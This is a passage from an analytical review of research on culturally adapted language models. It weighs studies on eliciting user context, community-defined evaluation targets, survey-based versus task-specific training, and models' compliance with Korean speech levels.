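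*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a more ordinary situation, in which a user wants practical help and gradually reveals the relevant facts. In one conversation, a Malaysian Chinese father is arranging a wedding tea ceremony at a hotel. He mentions incense only in his third message, when he complains that the assistant has overlooked fire safety. Across 18 models and ten Asian countries, the assistants avoided every hidden taboo and safety trap in 81% of conversations on average, and GPT-5.4 did best with 91%. Giving GPT-5 mini the user's background and the list of taboos in advance raised its share by only 5.5 points, so even perfect questions would have helped that model little. But these simulated users volunteered a good deal, as the father did, and real users may volunteer much less. GPT-5 mini also played the users and judged the results.

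### Can questions replace stored knowledge?

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on learning from the user, although its simulated users differed in how they liked things explained, not in culture. On its scale, 0 is a generic answer and 100 is one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. The ranges cover four subjects.

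| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| A small model told to ask informative questions | 18–31 |
| No questions; assume the average user's preferences | 72–82 |
| Five questions, chosen with knowledge of which preferences go together | 77–87 |

Knowing what people usually want helped far more than asking questions without that knowledge. Well-chosen questions then added 4 to 6 points, because one answer could reveal several preferences. For example, a user who dislikes a chatty tone often wants formal definitions as well. When the researchers removed the information about which preferences go together, asking more questions was barely better than assuming average preferences. A larger model would probably ask better questions than the small one in the table, but partly because it knows more about people. Average preferences also poorly suit users who are far from the average, and these are the users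 Saha and colleagues most want to help.

Saha and colleagues partly accept this point. They call culture a good prior for a new user, meaning a first guess that the conversation can correct, and a first guess about Koreans is stored knowledge about Korea. In their abstract, they say a model requires meta-cultural competence and not cultural knowledge, but they later ask developers to test for this competence "in addition to" knowledge. The later version is much easier to defend. Even when asking the user works, it is another way to supply domain representation, like retrieving a guide.

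A model could ask the niece in Seoul how she normally speaks to her aunt, and her answer would settle the choice between *haeyo* and *hae*. But the model would ask only if it already knew that the verb ending depends on the relationship. Her answer also wouldn't reveal that the apology should come before the refusal. She may have followed that rule all her life without putting it into words, and if asked how her family declines invitations, she might just say "politely".

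Showing her two drafts would probably work better, since people can often recognise a rude message without being able to say what is wrong with it. Choosing between them takes little effort, but the model has to be able to write the good draft. The method also depends on her having grown up with the custom, so it would work less well for someone who had just married into a Korean family.

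## The case for letting communities set the target

Showing the niece two drafts works because she can recognise the polite one. A developer who wants to test a model on thousands of such messages needs other people to make that judgement, and some researchers think this step should come first. They argue that until members of the culture have said what a good response would be, a score only measures agreement with whoever wrote the answer key, and nobody can judge whether a model knows enough, can use enough forms of expression or interprets its users well.

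*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* makes this case for values. Researchers have worked hard on moving models towards a target, it argues, and have left the target vague. It defines alignment with a community *c* roughly as

*P*(*s* | *x*, model answering for *c*) ≈ *P*(*s* | *x*, members of *c*)

where *x* is a culturally sensitive question and *s* records how strongly an answer expresses each of a set of values. Anyone can estimate the left side by running the model many times, but the right side takes people. The model also has to match the whole spread of people's answers, so one that always gave the commonest Korean answer would fail.

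### Recruiting people in four cultures

In October 2026, researchers at Microsoft and five universities described Re³Culture, a dataset they built to cover China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The paper's abstract gives the number of participants as more than 700, and its tally of the finished data gives 924.

Prolific, a website where academics often recruit participants, had only a few dozen people from China or Singapore, so the researchers recruited through local agencies. Besides nationality, they screened people on length of residence, main language, family background and the culture they identified with. They then looked for a mix of ages and genders, as well as a mix of regions in China, of big-city and other residents in Japan and South Korea, and of ethnic groups in Singapore. Everyone had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models, which probably excluded some older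 and rural people.

Participants filled in two questionnaires about values. They then picked a topic, such as family and kinship, and wrote a few rules about how people in their culture should behave. Next they chose a question they considered realistic, important and distinctive of their culture, ranked the values that bore on it, wrote an answer and listed responses to avoid. They ranked and answered twice, once as they thought their community would expect and once as they personally thought right. A niece may disapprove of white lies and still know that her relatives expect her to make an excuse. If a dataset doesn't record which view she was reporting, a developer can't tell which one a model has learned.

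However, GPT-5.2 screened the questions, and the values offered for each question came from answers that models had given while playing members of various cultures. Participants could add their own values, but a ready-made list tends to steer people. Reviewers also returned descriptions of community norms that they thought only a very small minority would accept. Reviewers asked for revisions if someone's personal and community answers were very similar more than 80% of the time, which builds in some of the difference that the two sets of answers should reveal. The 80% rule didn't apply to the questionnaires, which provide the main comparison between groups.

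### Differences within a culture

One of the questionnaires, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, covers ten basic values such as tradition, security and self-direction. Answers run from 0 to 5, and each value is scored relative to the person's own average. These scores differed by an average of 0.354 between two cultures and 0.306 between two demographic groups within a culture. The gap between older and younger people in one country may therefore be nearly as wide as the gap between two countries.

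Some of the gap within cultures is probably noise, because averages from small groups are less reliable. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.8, two random groups of 20 people would differ by about 0.2 on average by chance, and two groups of 186 (the size of the Japanese and Korean samples) by less than 0.07. The researchers compared demographic groups with random subsets and found that the random subsets were closer to the full sample. But the smallest random subsets held a fifth of the participants, which is 37 people in Japan, and some demographic groups may well have been smaller. Groups within a culture do differ, but it is less certain that they differ almost as much as whole cultures.

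Asking a model to play the participants would be much cheaper. The researchers tried this by giving models the demographic profiles of real people. The simulated participants varied less from one profile to the next than the human groups did. They resembled adults under 45 more than older ones, and in Singapore they resembled Chinese, Malay and Indian residents more than smaller groups such as Eurasians. Random subsets of real people matched their community much better than the simulated participants did.

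In nearly every case, the simulations were also closer to what participants thought their community believed than to what participants themselves believed. One would expect this if text records public expectations better than private doubts. The set-up may explain part of the lack of variety, because the researchers took one answer per profile and ran these simulations at a low temperature, which makes a model stick to its most probable answers.

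### From questionnaires and ratings to real requests

Even an accurate survey of a community may be a poor guide to how its members would handle a particular request. Re³Culture allows a direct test because the same people filled in the questionnaire and ranked values for concrete questions. GPT-5.4 sorted the ranked values into Schwartz's ten categories, and the researchers checked whether each person's questionnaire put them in the same order. The order matched for about 53% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Other people's questionnaires predicted the rankings less well the more they differed from the participant's own, so the signal seems to be real but tiny.

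The figure shows that a questionnaire barely helps to predict which of two relevant values a person will put first. The test was hard because it compared a participant's first choice only with the other values the same person had selected for that question, usually one or two. A questionnaire might be quite good at predicting that somebody will think of family duty at all, which this test wouldn't show. Any sorting mistakes by GPT-5.4 would also pull the result towards 50%.

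Which value gets more weight also depends on the subject. In questions about law and rights, conformity got more weight than self-direction (0.20 against 0.15 of the total), but in questions about personal life choices, self-direction got much more (0.36 against 0.12). A developer who wants to know how Koreans turn down invitations should therefore ask about that situation specifically.

Ratings of responses have a different weakness, which is that they may not reflect the raters' culture. Post-training often relies on people choosing the better of two replies. The researchers examined people's reasons for their preferences using PRISM, an older dataset in which people from many countries chatted with models and explained which responses they preferred. GPT-5.4 sorted the reasons given in 775 conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement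 with the user's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual content. Even among the replies that differed most in the values they expressed, only 10.4% of explanations mentioned agreement with the user's values.

People don't always write down why they preferred a reply, and someone put off by its values may just call it unhelpful. The 11.4% therefore measures how often people mention values, and values may affect their preferences more often than that. Either way, a developer can't infer a cultural judgement from a preference alone. Orlowski and colleagues want to train models on ratings by people who recognise culturally grounded responses, which could still work if the raters judge cultural fit separately from usefulness.

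People with different values can also give the same answer. Two Singaporeans agreed that neighbours shouldn't press anyone to set the air-conditioning to 25°C in a heatwave. One gave priority to educating people with facts, the other to freedom of choice. This difference hardly matters for a single reply, since the advice is the same, but it matters when a model has to extend what it learned to a new case. If the power supply were about to fail during a heatwave, for example, the two might well disagree.

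### Workshops in Pakistan, Sri Lanka and India

Re³Culture records what people think, but they still have to fill in forms. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) let people discuss what a good output would be. They applied Ryle's distinction between thick and thin description to evaluation. The outputs were images, not text. Thirty-seven people took part, 11 each in Pakistan and Sri Lanka and 15 in India. Participants wrote prompts about their own surroundings, such as a group of Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore, and judged the resulting images individually. Then they met for workshops of about four hours. The researchers deliberately didn't tell them what "good" meant.

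The participants' complaints fell into five groups.

| Dimension | What people asked | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Does the object look as it really does? | Wrong shape for Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower |
| Missingness | Has the picture left out something typical? | No beaches or railway stations in pictures of Sri Lanka |
| Specificity | Does it show this group or a neighbouring one? | Pakistani women in dress that looked Arab |
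| Coherence | Do the parts belong together? | People boating at a Sikh temple |
| Connotation | What does the picture imply about us? | Beards on all the Pakistani men |

A test of factual accuracy would catch the wrong tower but could easily pass the boating picture, because the temple and the boats might each be accurate. Some participants could tell that a picture was wrong but could only say that it had the wrong "vibe", which a written checklist would not cover. Participants also learned about their own country. One described how people in Skardu, in the north of Pakistan, celebrate Nauroz with egg-breaking contests, and another had never heard of the holiday in Lahore or Karachi.

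Qadri and colleagues didn't score the same pictures with a standard benchmark, so their study shows what people notice but not how much of it a good fixed test would miss. Once workshop participants have mentioned beards, anyone can add beards to a checklist, so the workshop is most valuable for discovering what the checklist should contain.

The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how far this applies to text. A picture of people on a street in Lahore has to show them wearing something, but a message can leave out almost every detail, so missingness matters less in a two-line refusal than in a picture of Sri Lanka. Coherence and connotation apply to text more easily. For example, a Korean message that opens in a breezy American style and continues with correct *haeyo* endings is mismatched in the same way as a picture of boats at a temple.

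### What people in nine countries call important

Communities can also say what matters most in their culture. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey answers from people in nine countries, who were asked an open question about which artifacts, practices or other attributes they considered most important in their culture. A model sorted the answers into categories such as cuisine, customs and architecture. The researchers then gave 85 differently worded requests about each country to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, collected 425 responses from each model for each country, and counted how often the same categories appeared.

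People's answers focused on architecture and physical spaces, which made up 45% of the labels on average, compared with 14% for customs, 7% for cuisine and just under 7% for values and beliefs. Cuisine's share was 14% in France but only 1.4% in India. The emphasis in the models' answers was spread much more evenly across categories. GPT-4o and Claude also matched people's priorities less well in countries culturally further from the United States, while Gemini showed no clear trend.

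MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues conclude that the models' outputs reflect a tourist's view and neglect deeper social values. This conclusion fits poorly with their own survey, in which many people named sights such as the Colosseum or the Berlin Wall when asked what mattered most, and few mentioned values.

The method also makes an even spread across categories more likely in the models' answers. Many people wrote only a few words, which can fit only one or two categories. The models wrote long descriptions, often after being asked for everything they knew about a country, and each category counted once however briefly it came up. A long answer about almost any country will mention food, festivals and buildings, and that may be what someone who asks for everything wants.

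The most striking number in the study is the correlation of about 0.97 between the three models' errors, which the researchers attribute to a bias in how all such models learn. The arithmetic suggests a duller explanation. An error here is the model's share for a category minus the people's share, so the same human figures go into every model's errors. Suppose each model spread its attention evenly, apart from unrelated fluctuations with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The human averages have a standard deviation of about 12 points, so the errors of any two models would correlate at about

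12² ÷ (12² + 2²) = 0.97.

The models may still share a bias, but this figure can't show it. More generally, a community's answer is a useful target only if the question resembles the task. For example, knowing that Italians are proud of the Colosseum doesn't help a model work out how an Italian would like to decline a dinner invitation.

### When members disagree

Participants at the workshop in Pakistan couldn't agree on how a model should picture Pakistani women. One thought it should show the traditional dress most women wear rather than the Western clothes of a small minority. Another wanted at least one picture in four to show a woman from a more modern setting. They also argued about street scenes. One said ambassadors would want flattering pictures, while people like the participants wanted the stray cats and electricity poles left in.

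Disagreement also shows up when people judge alone. *CulturalFrames* (2025), a study of generated images, asked annotators to explain their scores. Some gave the same reason but different scores, and in a few cases annotators noticed different faults in the same image. An average score would hide both kinds of disagreement, but the written reasons show which one occurred.

*CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) had five people in each of 12 countries judge short conversations in which an AI might have behaved badly, for example by encouraging a delusion or using a stereotype. The majority view was the same in every country on only one of the 11 questions of judgement tested. On four, the majority said yes in some countries and no in others. A model had adapted each conversation to the country, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the texts. Five people are also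 a very small sample of Nigeria or India.

Ayad and colleagues also tried four models as judges. The models agreed most with the human majority in the countries where people agreed most with one another. Models are therefore least reliable as substitutes for human judges where a community is divided, which is also where its members most need to be consulted.

Members do seem to agree fairly well about which norms belong to a culture, even if they argue about how much each one should count. For *ScopeBench* (2026), three annotators checked whether each of 3,323 norms was specific to one culture or universal, and all three agreed on 97.4% of them. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the list includes only norms for which at least two annotators had accepted the proposed label. When people labelled norms from scratch, their agreement was still 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is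 chance.

Many benchmarks nevertheless settle every dispute by majority vote. AlKhamissi and colleagues list six that do, including NormAd, the test with the clean plate in Egypt. They object that majority voting treats dissent as error, and that a handful of annotators can't represent every class, generation and religion in a group. They would prefer benchmarks that record where people disagree and accept several correct answers.

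Suppose 70 of 100 users come from families that expect a reason with every refusal, and 30 come from families that find such reasons insincere.

| What the model does | Majority users suited | Minority users suited | All users suited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the majority | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Matches the spread of opinion at random | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Finds out which custom the user's family follows | 100% | 100% | 100% |

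Majority rule never gives the minority suitable replies. Matching the spread of views, as the definition behind Re³Culture requires, gives them some suitable replies, but at random, and most people across the two groups do worse than under majority rule. Matching makes sense when a user asks what Koreans think about something, but much less when a user wants a letter written. The case in the last row requires only a record of both customs and some way of telling which applies. This is a reason to collect disagreements rather than average them. Collecting them also helps groups that are a minority in one place and the majority in another. A Kashmiri participant in the workshops pointed out that adding women in hijabs counts as diversity elsewhere but just shows the majority in Kashmir.

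Cost is a more practical objection. Re³Culture's agencies charged between $15 and $28.50 an hour for each participant. If everyone worked for three hours, roughly the minimum, the total would be about $65,000. A large AI company could easily afford that, but it covers only the values of four countries, and there are thousands of communities and many kinds of request. Workshops take more effort per person and don't produce a number for comparing two models. Qadri and colleagues admit that their method is hard to scale, and they want it to complement fixed tests, not replace them. The work would also need repeating because cultures change; one participant thought the pictures showed the Pakistan of the 1970s.

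### Being good and being known to be good

Suppose nobody had surveyed Koreans about refusals, and a model wrote the niece a message with the apology first, consistent *haeyo* endings and no invented excuse. Her aunt would take it well. A later survey wouldn't improve the message, but it would let a developer who knows no Korean find out that it was good. A target defined by people is therefore needed to know that an output is good, but it isn't a fourth requirement for producing one, alongside domain representation, output range and intent adaptation.

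Koreans decide what counts as a polite refusal by how they write refusals and react to them, and no other fact makes a refusal polite. A model can learn from that practice without anyone stating a target. The practice is necessary, and the survey is one way of observing it.

The reply is stronger where there is no settled practice to observe. The participants in Pakistan disagreed about how a model should depict Pakistani women by default, and their aims shifted as they talked. Someone has to choose, and people may reasonably object if outsiders choose for them, even if the choice is flattering. Consulting the community is then part of making the choice fairly, as well as a way to check it. This argument is about defaults, though, and a user who says which kind of woman she wants to see has mostly settled the question for her own picture.

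Users also need to judge the responses. Korean readers might well approve of the draft that blames a work deadline, even though the niece didn't want an excuse. Communities therefore have the better claim to judge whether a response follows their norms, and users have the better claim to judge whether it serves their purpose. An experiment that tests whether one requirement can replace another needs both kinds of judge.

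## Can general cultural knowledge replace knowledge of the task?

Domain representation requires knowledge that fits the domain of use, but many developers hope an easier approach will be enough. They teach a model a culture's broad values, such as respect for parents or trust in strangers, and expect the model to apply them to any task. Other researchers think the knowledge has to fit the task, because people can rarely work out what to do from a value alone. A guest in Egypt, for instance, couldn't infer from respect for a host that they should leave some food on the plate.

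*CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to rely on broad values. The researchers took 50 questions from the World Values Survey, along with the typical answers in each of nine cultures. For example, the typical response to the claim that men make better political leaders than women was "strongly agree" for Arabic culture and "disagree" for English-speaking culture. They used GPT-4 to reword the questions, kept the answers the same, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the result for about $6. They then tested the model on 59 sets of texts in which it had to detect content such as hate speech, threats and spam. Although it had been fine-tuned only on survey opinions, it beat the original GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average.

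Li and colleagues justify this with a theory from psychology that people behave consistently with their attitudes, citing a 1981 chapter by Russell Fazio and Mark Zanna. *From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites the same chapter as evidence that attitudes and behaviour often diverge. Fazio and Zanna themselves argued that attitudes predict behaviour better when people have formed them through direct experience. The evidence from Re³Culture counts against the broad-values approach, since people's questionnaire answers barely predicted which value they would put first in a concrete situation.

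### How CultureManager works

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, argue that survey answers about the importance of family don't help a model much in recognising offensive language. Their system, CultureManager, instead produces training data for each task. A developer supplies lists of cultures and tasks, along with some unlabelled example texts for each task. The system then works in five steps.

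1. GPT-4o writes web searches for each culture and task. Some are specific to the task, such as a search for how Spaniards express negative opinions on social media, and others look for wider background.
2. A search program fetches the top ten pages for each query, and GPT-4o summarises them.
3. GPT-4o turns each summary into labelled examples in the task's format, half of them positive. One positive example for detecting stereotypes mentions foreigners who think that Spaniards live on paella and sangría.
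4. The developer trains one adapter per culture on about 1,000 of these examples, covering all of that culture's tasks.
5. When a new text arrives, the model names the culture it seems to belong to, and the system switches on that culture's adapter. If no culture on the list fits, the original model answers alone.

An adapter changes the model's behaviour by adding to its weights:

*W*′ = *W* + *s* · *B*(*c*)*A*(*c*)

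Here *W* is a large table of the model's original weights, *A*(*c*) and *B*(*c*) are much thinner tables for culture *c*, and *s* is a fixed scale.

The fifth step, called routing, picked the right culture for 90% to 99.6% of the texts, depending on the task. But each culture in this test had its own language, so the model only had to recognise the language. A Korean applicant who asks in Korean for help with a letter to a Dutch firm would probably get the Korean adapter, which is the wrong one for the letter.

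The main experiments cover five national cultures, with two tasks each in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Spanish and Turkish. The abstract of the February 2026 version mentions ten, which a later version corrects.

### Results on ten tasks

Zhang and colleagues score each method by F1, which combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that the model was right to flag, and *recall* is the share of texts the model should have flagged that it did flag.

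F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Accuracy would be misleading here because only 72 of the 1,000 texts in the Chinese gender-bias test are biased. A model that flags nothing is right 93% of the time, but its F1 is 0. A model that flags 100 texts, 36 of them biased, has a precision of 0.36, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.42, or 42 on the scale below.

The table gives the average score on each language's two tasks for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. The reworded survey answers follow the CultureLLM method.

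| Method | Arabic | Bengali | Chinese | Spanish | Turkish | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.0 | 48.2 | 30.0 | 48.4 | 44.1 | 40.3 |
| Prompt only | 56.3 | 49.3 | 27.6 | 52.6 | 57.4 | 48.7 |
| Real task examples, no cultural data | 45.1 | 48.3 | 30.8 | 55.1 | 46.8 | 45.2 |
| Survey answers, one culture | 43.0 | 49.2 | 23.0 | 49.8 | 52.6 | 43.5 |
| Survey answers, all cultures | 37.6 | 48.3 | 23.6 | 45.4 | 44.5 | 39.9 |
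| Reworded survey answers, one culture | 49.7 | 46.3 | 31.8 | 53.4 | 58.5 | 47.9 |
| Reworded survey answers, all cultures | 56.6 | 49.3 | 36.4 | 50.6 | 57.9 | 50.2 |
| CultureManager | 57.2 | 51.5 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 61.7 | 54.9 |

CultureManager's advantage is largest in the Chinese results. Training on plain survey answers lowered the untrained model's score from 30.0 to 23.0, while CultureManager raised it to 49.6.

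However, a prompt alone scored 76.2 at detecting offensive Arabic, while CultureManager scored 69.4. The prompt outlined some ideas from anthropology and told the model to answer as a married, upper-middle-class man of 50 from the relevant culture. It included nothing about Arabic insults, yet it nearly doubled the untrained model's score of 38.7, so the model must already have contained a good deal of information about them. The same prompt scored 0 on Chinese gender bias, so it is hard to recommend.

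CultureManager's lead also varies more across tasks than the averages suggest. The highest-scoring of the four survey-trained versions, chosen separately for each task, came within 2 points of CultureManager on five tasks and beat it on two more, although choosing the best version after seeing the results favors the surveys. CultureManager led by 4 points on Bengali threats, 9 on negative opinions in Spanish and 17 on Chinese spam.

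Spam is an odd place for cultural training to do best. Zhang and colleagues themselves point out that it often has few cultural markers. The balance of the training examples may explain some of the gain. Half of CultureManager's examples were positive, and 48% of the messages in the Chinese spam test are spam, so a model that simply learned to flag about half of all messages would have improved. A program that flagged every message would score 65.0, slightly more than CultureManager's 63.5. (This assumes the usual F1. If the researchers averaged the F1 for spam and for ordinary messages, that program would score only 33. But then a program that never found any gender bias would score 48 on the other Chinese task, where CultureManager scored 35.6.)

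Results for larger models are also mixed. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, CultureManager raised the Bengali average from 33.0 to 50.7 but the Arabic average only from 65.1 to 67.6, about the same as with the prompt. In the later version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues compare the small model with GPT-5.1, which had no special training. GPT-5.1 did better in Arabic, Bengali and Turkish and worse in Chinese and Spanish. It scored only 41.4 on Chinese spam, though it seems unlikely that it contained less knowledge about China than a small Llama trained on 1,000 synthetic examples.

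### Removing parts of the system

Zhang and colleagues also removed CultureManager's components one at a time. The system did badly in Chinese without the broad searches, but when only the task-specific searches were removed, it did about as well as the full system in every language except Spanish. Such a small loss is surprising because the method's main idea is to fit the data to the task.

But this version still had plenty of information about the task. In the published instructions, even the broad searches name the task and leave out only the example texts, and GPT-4o wrote the training data in the task's format. So general material about a culture may be nearly as good as material found for the task, provided that something converts it into training examples for the task, which never happens with survey answers.

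In a further experiment, training on survey answers and then on CultureManager's examples beat either kind of training alone in four of the five languages. Training on broad values therefore seems to help when added to task training, though it is a poor substitute.

### How survey training flattens cultures

If survey training teaches a culture's values, it should help most with that culture. Adilazuarda and colleagues tested this by training an adapter on the survey answers of each of ten cultures and trying every adapter on offensive texts from all ten. They calculated

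*distinctiveness* = the average, over cultures, of (F1 of the culture's own adapter ÷ F1 of the best adapter for that culture).

A score of 1 means that every culture's own adapter did best. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.76. Its Spanish adapter, trained on answers from Argentina and Mexico, was best for eight of the ten cultures, including Arabic, German and Turkish. On Arabic texts, the Arabic adapter's score was only 42% of the Spanish adapter's. Mexican values are very unlikely to be a better guide to Arabic insults than Arab values, so the training must have taught the model something other than cultural values.

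Part of what the model learned from the training was how to answer. It gave unusable answers to 21% of the texts before the training and 11% afterwards. Its F1 still didn't improve (30.0 before, and 28.0 or 29.6 afterwards, depending on the table in the paper), which suggests that its judgement of the texts got slightly worse.

The researchers then added two kinds of narrative to the survey answers: Wikipedia articles about each culture, and the etiquette stories from NormAd.

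| Training data | Llama: distinctiveness | Llama: F1 | Gemma: distinctiveness | Gemma: F1 | Qwen: distinctiveness | Qwen: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey only | 0.76 | 29.6 | 0.81 | 39.2 | 0.92 | 48.1 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 31.2 | 0.80 | 37.3 | 0.90 | 46.0 |
| Survey and stories | 0.89 | 40.9 | 0.83 | 40.0 | 0.94 | 47.7 |
| All three | 0.76 | 38.2 | 0.73 | 37.9 | 0.86 | 44.1 |

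Stories consistently made the adapters more distinct, as Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude about narratives in general. But Wikipedia lowered the distinctness score in two models, and using everything together was never better than using the survey alone. The stories also improved F1 greatly in Llama but hardly at all in the other models. Even in Llama with the stories added, only the Spanish adapter was the best for its own culture. The distinctness score rose because the other adapters came closer to the best one without overtaking it.

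Training a model on survey answers can make its answers for different countries more alike, even on the survey itself. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six small models on answers from 14 countries. They measured how much answers differ between people from different countries, on a scale from 0 to 100. Real people scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards, even though they matched individual people's answers better. This is possible because the most common answer matches a person's own answer about half the time, so a model can gain accuracy by giving that answer for everyone.

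A larger model showed the same pattern. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on survey answers from 12 countries. It became the most accurate of the 16 models tested, but the spread of its answers for Nigerians was only 11% of the real spread. On whether a man may be justified in beating his wife, it predicted "never" for all 1,544 people, while real Kenyans averaged 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. Some narrowing is unavoidable because no model can predict all of a person's answers from a short description. But Ziaei estimates that the best possible guesses would keep about 31% of the spread on average.

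### Do cultures interfere with one another?

CultureManager has separate adapters because people from different cultures can give opposite answers to the same question, as they do about women in politics. A model that learns both answers with one set of extra weights may settle on an answer between the two. *CuMA* addresses the same problem by using different mixtures of adapters for users from different backgrounds.

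When Zhang and colleagues replaced the separate adapters with a single one, CultureManager's scores dropped sharply. But only the spam task appeared in more than one language (Chinese and Turkish), so pooling five cultures also meant pooling nine tasks. The tasks may have interfered with one another more than the cultures did.

Pooling cultures often does little harm when they share a format. In the table of ten tasks, pooling lowered the mean by 3.6 points for the plain survey answers but raised it by 2.2 for the reworded ones. Adilazuarda and colleagues' pooled adapter raised Llama's average from 28.0 to 34.6 and did better for every culture except Greek, although they also warn about interference. In *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026), one adapter for Chinese, Indonesian and Sinhala was right 79.6% of the time, compared with 77.0% for separate adapters. Pooling did slightly worse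 in *CoCoA* (2026), where a single adapter for ten cultural settings achieved about 91% of the reduction in bias that ten separate adapters did.

### Separating knowledge from format

Nearly all of this evidence comes from classification. Of the 59 test sets that Li and colleagues used, 56 involve a choice between two labels, as do all ten of CultureManager's tasks. Other studies don't test models on tasks at all. *ACE-Align* (2026), for example, trains models on the World Values Survey and tests them on another survey. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that gains on a survey may not carry over to conversation. There is some evidence of transfer in the opposite direction, since *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) improved models' match with survey values by training them on simulated social conversations.

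Classification also makes it easy to mistake familiarity with the format for knowledge. Adilazuarda and colleagues found that, after training on the etiquette stories alone, Llama gave unusable answers to 72% of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biology and mathematics. Adding the survey answers to the training data reduced this to zero. The survey contains no biology, but it consists of questions with numbered options. The stories may have helped with classifying offensive texts for a similar reason, since each ends by asking whether somebody's behaviour was acceptable.

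Zhang and colleagues partly tested the effect of format by training a version on real task examples without cultural data. It averaged 45.2, well below CultureManager's 54.9, so a little practice at the task evidently wasn't enough. But this version had at most 200 examples per task, and few were positive. In Bengali, only about 5% would have contained racism. CultureManager had several hundred examples per task, evenly balanced between positive and negative.

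A fairer check would use adapters that already exist. Both the Chinese and the Turkish adapter had practice at detecting spam, so the researchers could try the Turkish one on Chinese messages and calculate

*effect of cultural knowledge* = F1 with the Chinese adapter − F1 with the Turkish adapter

*effect of practice at the task* = F1 with the Turkish adapter − F1 with no adapter.

If the two adapters did equally well, little of the gain on Chinese spam would come from anything specific to China. A second check would be to change the format after training, for instance by swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 or asking the model for a short explanation to a moderator. A model that has learned Arabic insults should handle that change better than one that has only learned to answer 1 half the time.

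Neither check involves writing anything for a reader. To test this with the message to the aunt, researchers could train one copy of a model on Koreans' survey answers, one on a general guide to Korean manners, and one on advice about declining invitations, using equal amounts of text. Korean readers would then judge the refusals each copy wrote. The survey answers would probably help least, because a model can't learn that the apology comes first from how many Koreans want to make their parents proud. The effect of the general guide is harder to predict. If it worked as well as the specific advice, broad knowledge of manners would be enough for family letters, though perhaps not for medical advice, where Sahu and colleagues found much less cultural text.

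## Can cultural knowledge make up for a narrow range of outputs?

The second draft to the aunt slipped from polite *haeyo* endings into casual *hae*, even though the model might have been able to identify the right one. It is hard to tell how often a model knows a norm but can't follow it, because a bad message could also result from not knowing the norm or failing to recall it.

One way to find out is to state the norm in the prompt. If the response still breaks the norm, not knowing it can't be the reason. This gives a rough measure:

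*expression failure* = 1 − *P*(response follows the norm | the prompt states the norm).

If this number is near zero for some form of writing, the model needs only knowledge, but if it is high, more knowledge won't help. Few studies report it directly, though several report something close to it.

### What the forms demand

Languages mark politeness in different parts of a sentence. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* explains that Korean has verb endings that suit the listener and also markers of respect for the people a sentence mentions. A niece telling her aunt about her father may need both. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), a study of emails translated into Japanese, describes adding a suffix such as *-san* or *-sama* to the recipient's name, leaving out the word "you", and apologizing briefly before a request.

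Javanese uses different words for different levels of politeness. "Me" is *kula* in formal speech and *aku* among friends, according to *LoraxBench* (2025), a set of tests for Indonesian languages. This makes output range hard to separate from knowledge, because a model that has never learned *kula* neither knows the formal word nor can produce it.

Other forms concern a whole text or exchange. An indirect refusal depends on the order of its parts, and ritual politeness depends on who offers and who declines. Genre affects structure and tone. *Research Borderlands* (2025) found that models without examples to imitate were poor at adapting writing to different research communities. This could mean either that the models didn't know a community's conventions or that they couldn't follow them. Answer format matters too, since a test may require a single letter where a person would want a paragraph.

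### Telling models which speech level to use

The clearest evidence comes from Korean speech levels, because Jeong and colleagues told the models which one to use. Eleven models answered drivers' questions in formal *hapsyo*, *haeyo* or *hae*, which the researchers assigned at random. A response passed only if every sentence had the right ending. The averages below come from the individual models' scores. (The paper's own averages for all eleven are somewhat higher, at 66%, 55% and 87%.)

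| Model | *Hapsyo* | *Haeyo* | *Hae* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 81% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49% | 83% | 96% |
| Average of six models from outside Korea | 70% | 64% | 94% |
| Average of five Korean models | 58% | 27% | 74% |
| Average of all eleven | 65% | 47% | 85% |

On average, the models failed more than half the time when told to use *haeyo*, the speech level most nieces would choose. Because the models didn't have to work out which level suited the listener, these failures were almost entirely failures of expression.

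Knowing more about Korea doesn't seem to solve the problem. HyperCLOVA X once beat GPT-4 on questions about North Korea, but two newer models from the same family kept to *haeyo* in only 22% and 52% of their responses. Some of the Korean models are fairly small, which may partly explain their poor results, but they have presumably learned from at least as much Korean text as Gemini has.

These all-or-nothing pass rates make the models seem worse than most readers would find them. If a response has four sentences and errors are independent, a 47% pass rate means that about 83% of sentences are right (0.83⁴ ≈ 0.47). The most common confusion was also between *haeyo* and *hapsyo*, which are both polite and which Koreans often mix in conversation. Confusing these two would bother an aunt much less than a slip into *hae*.

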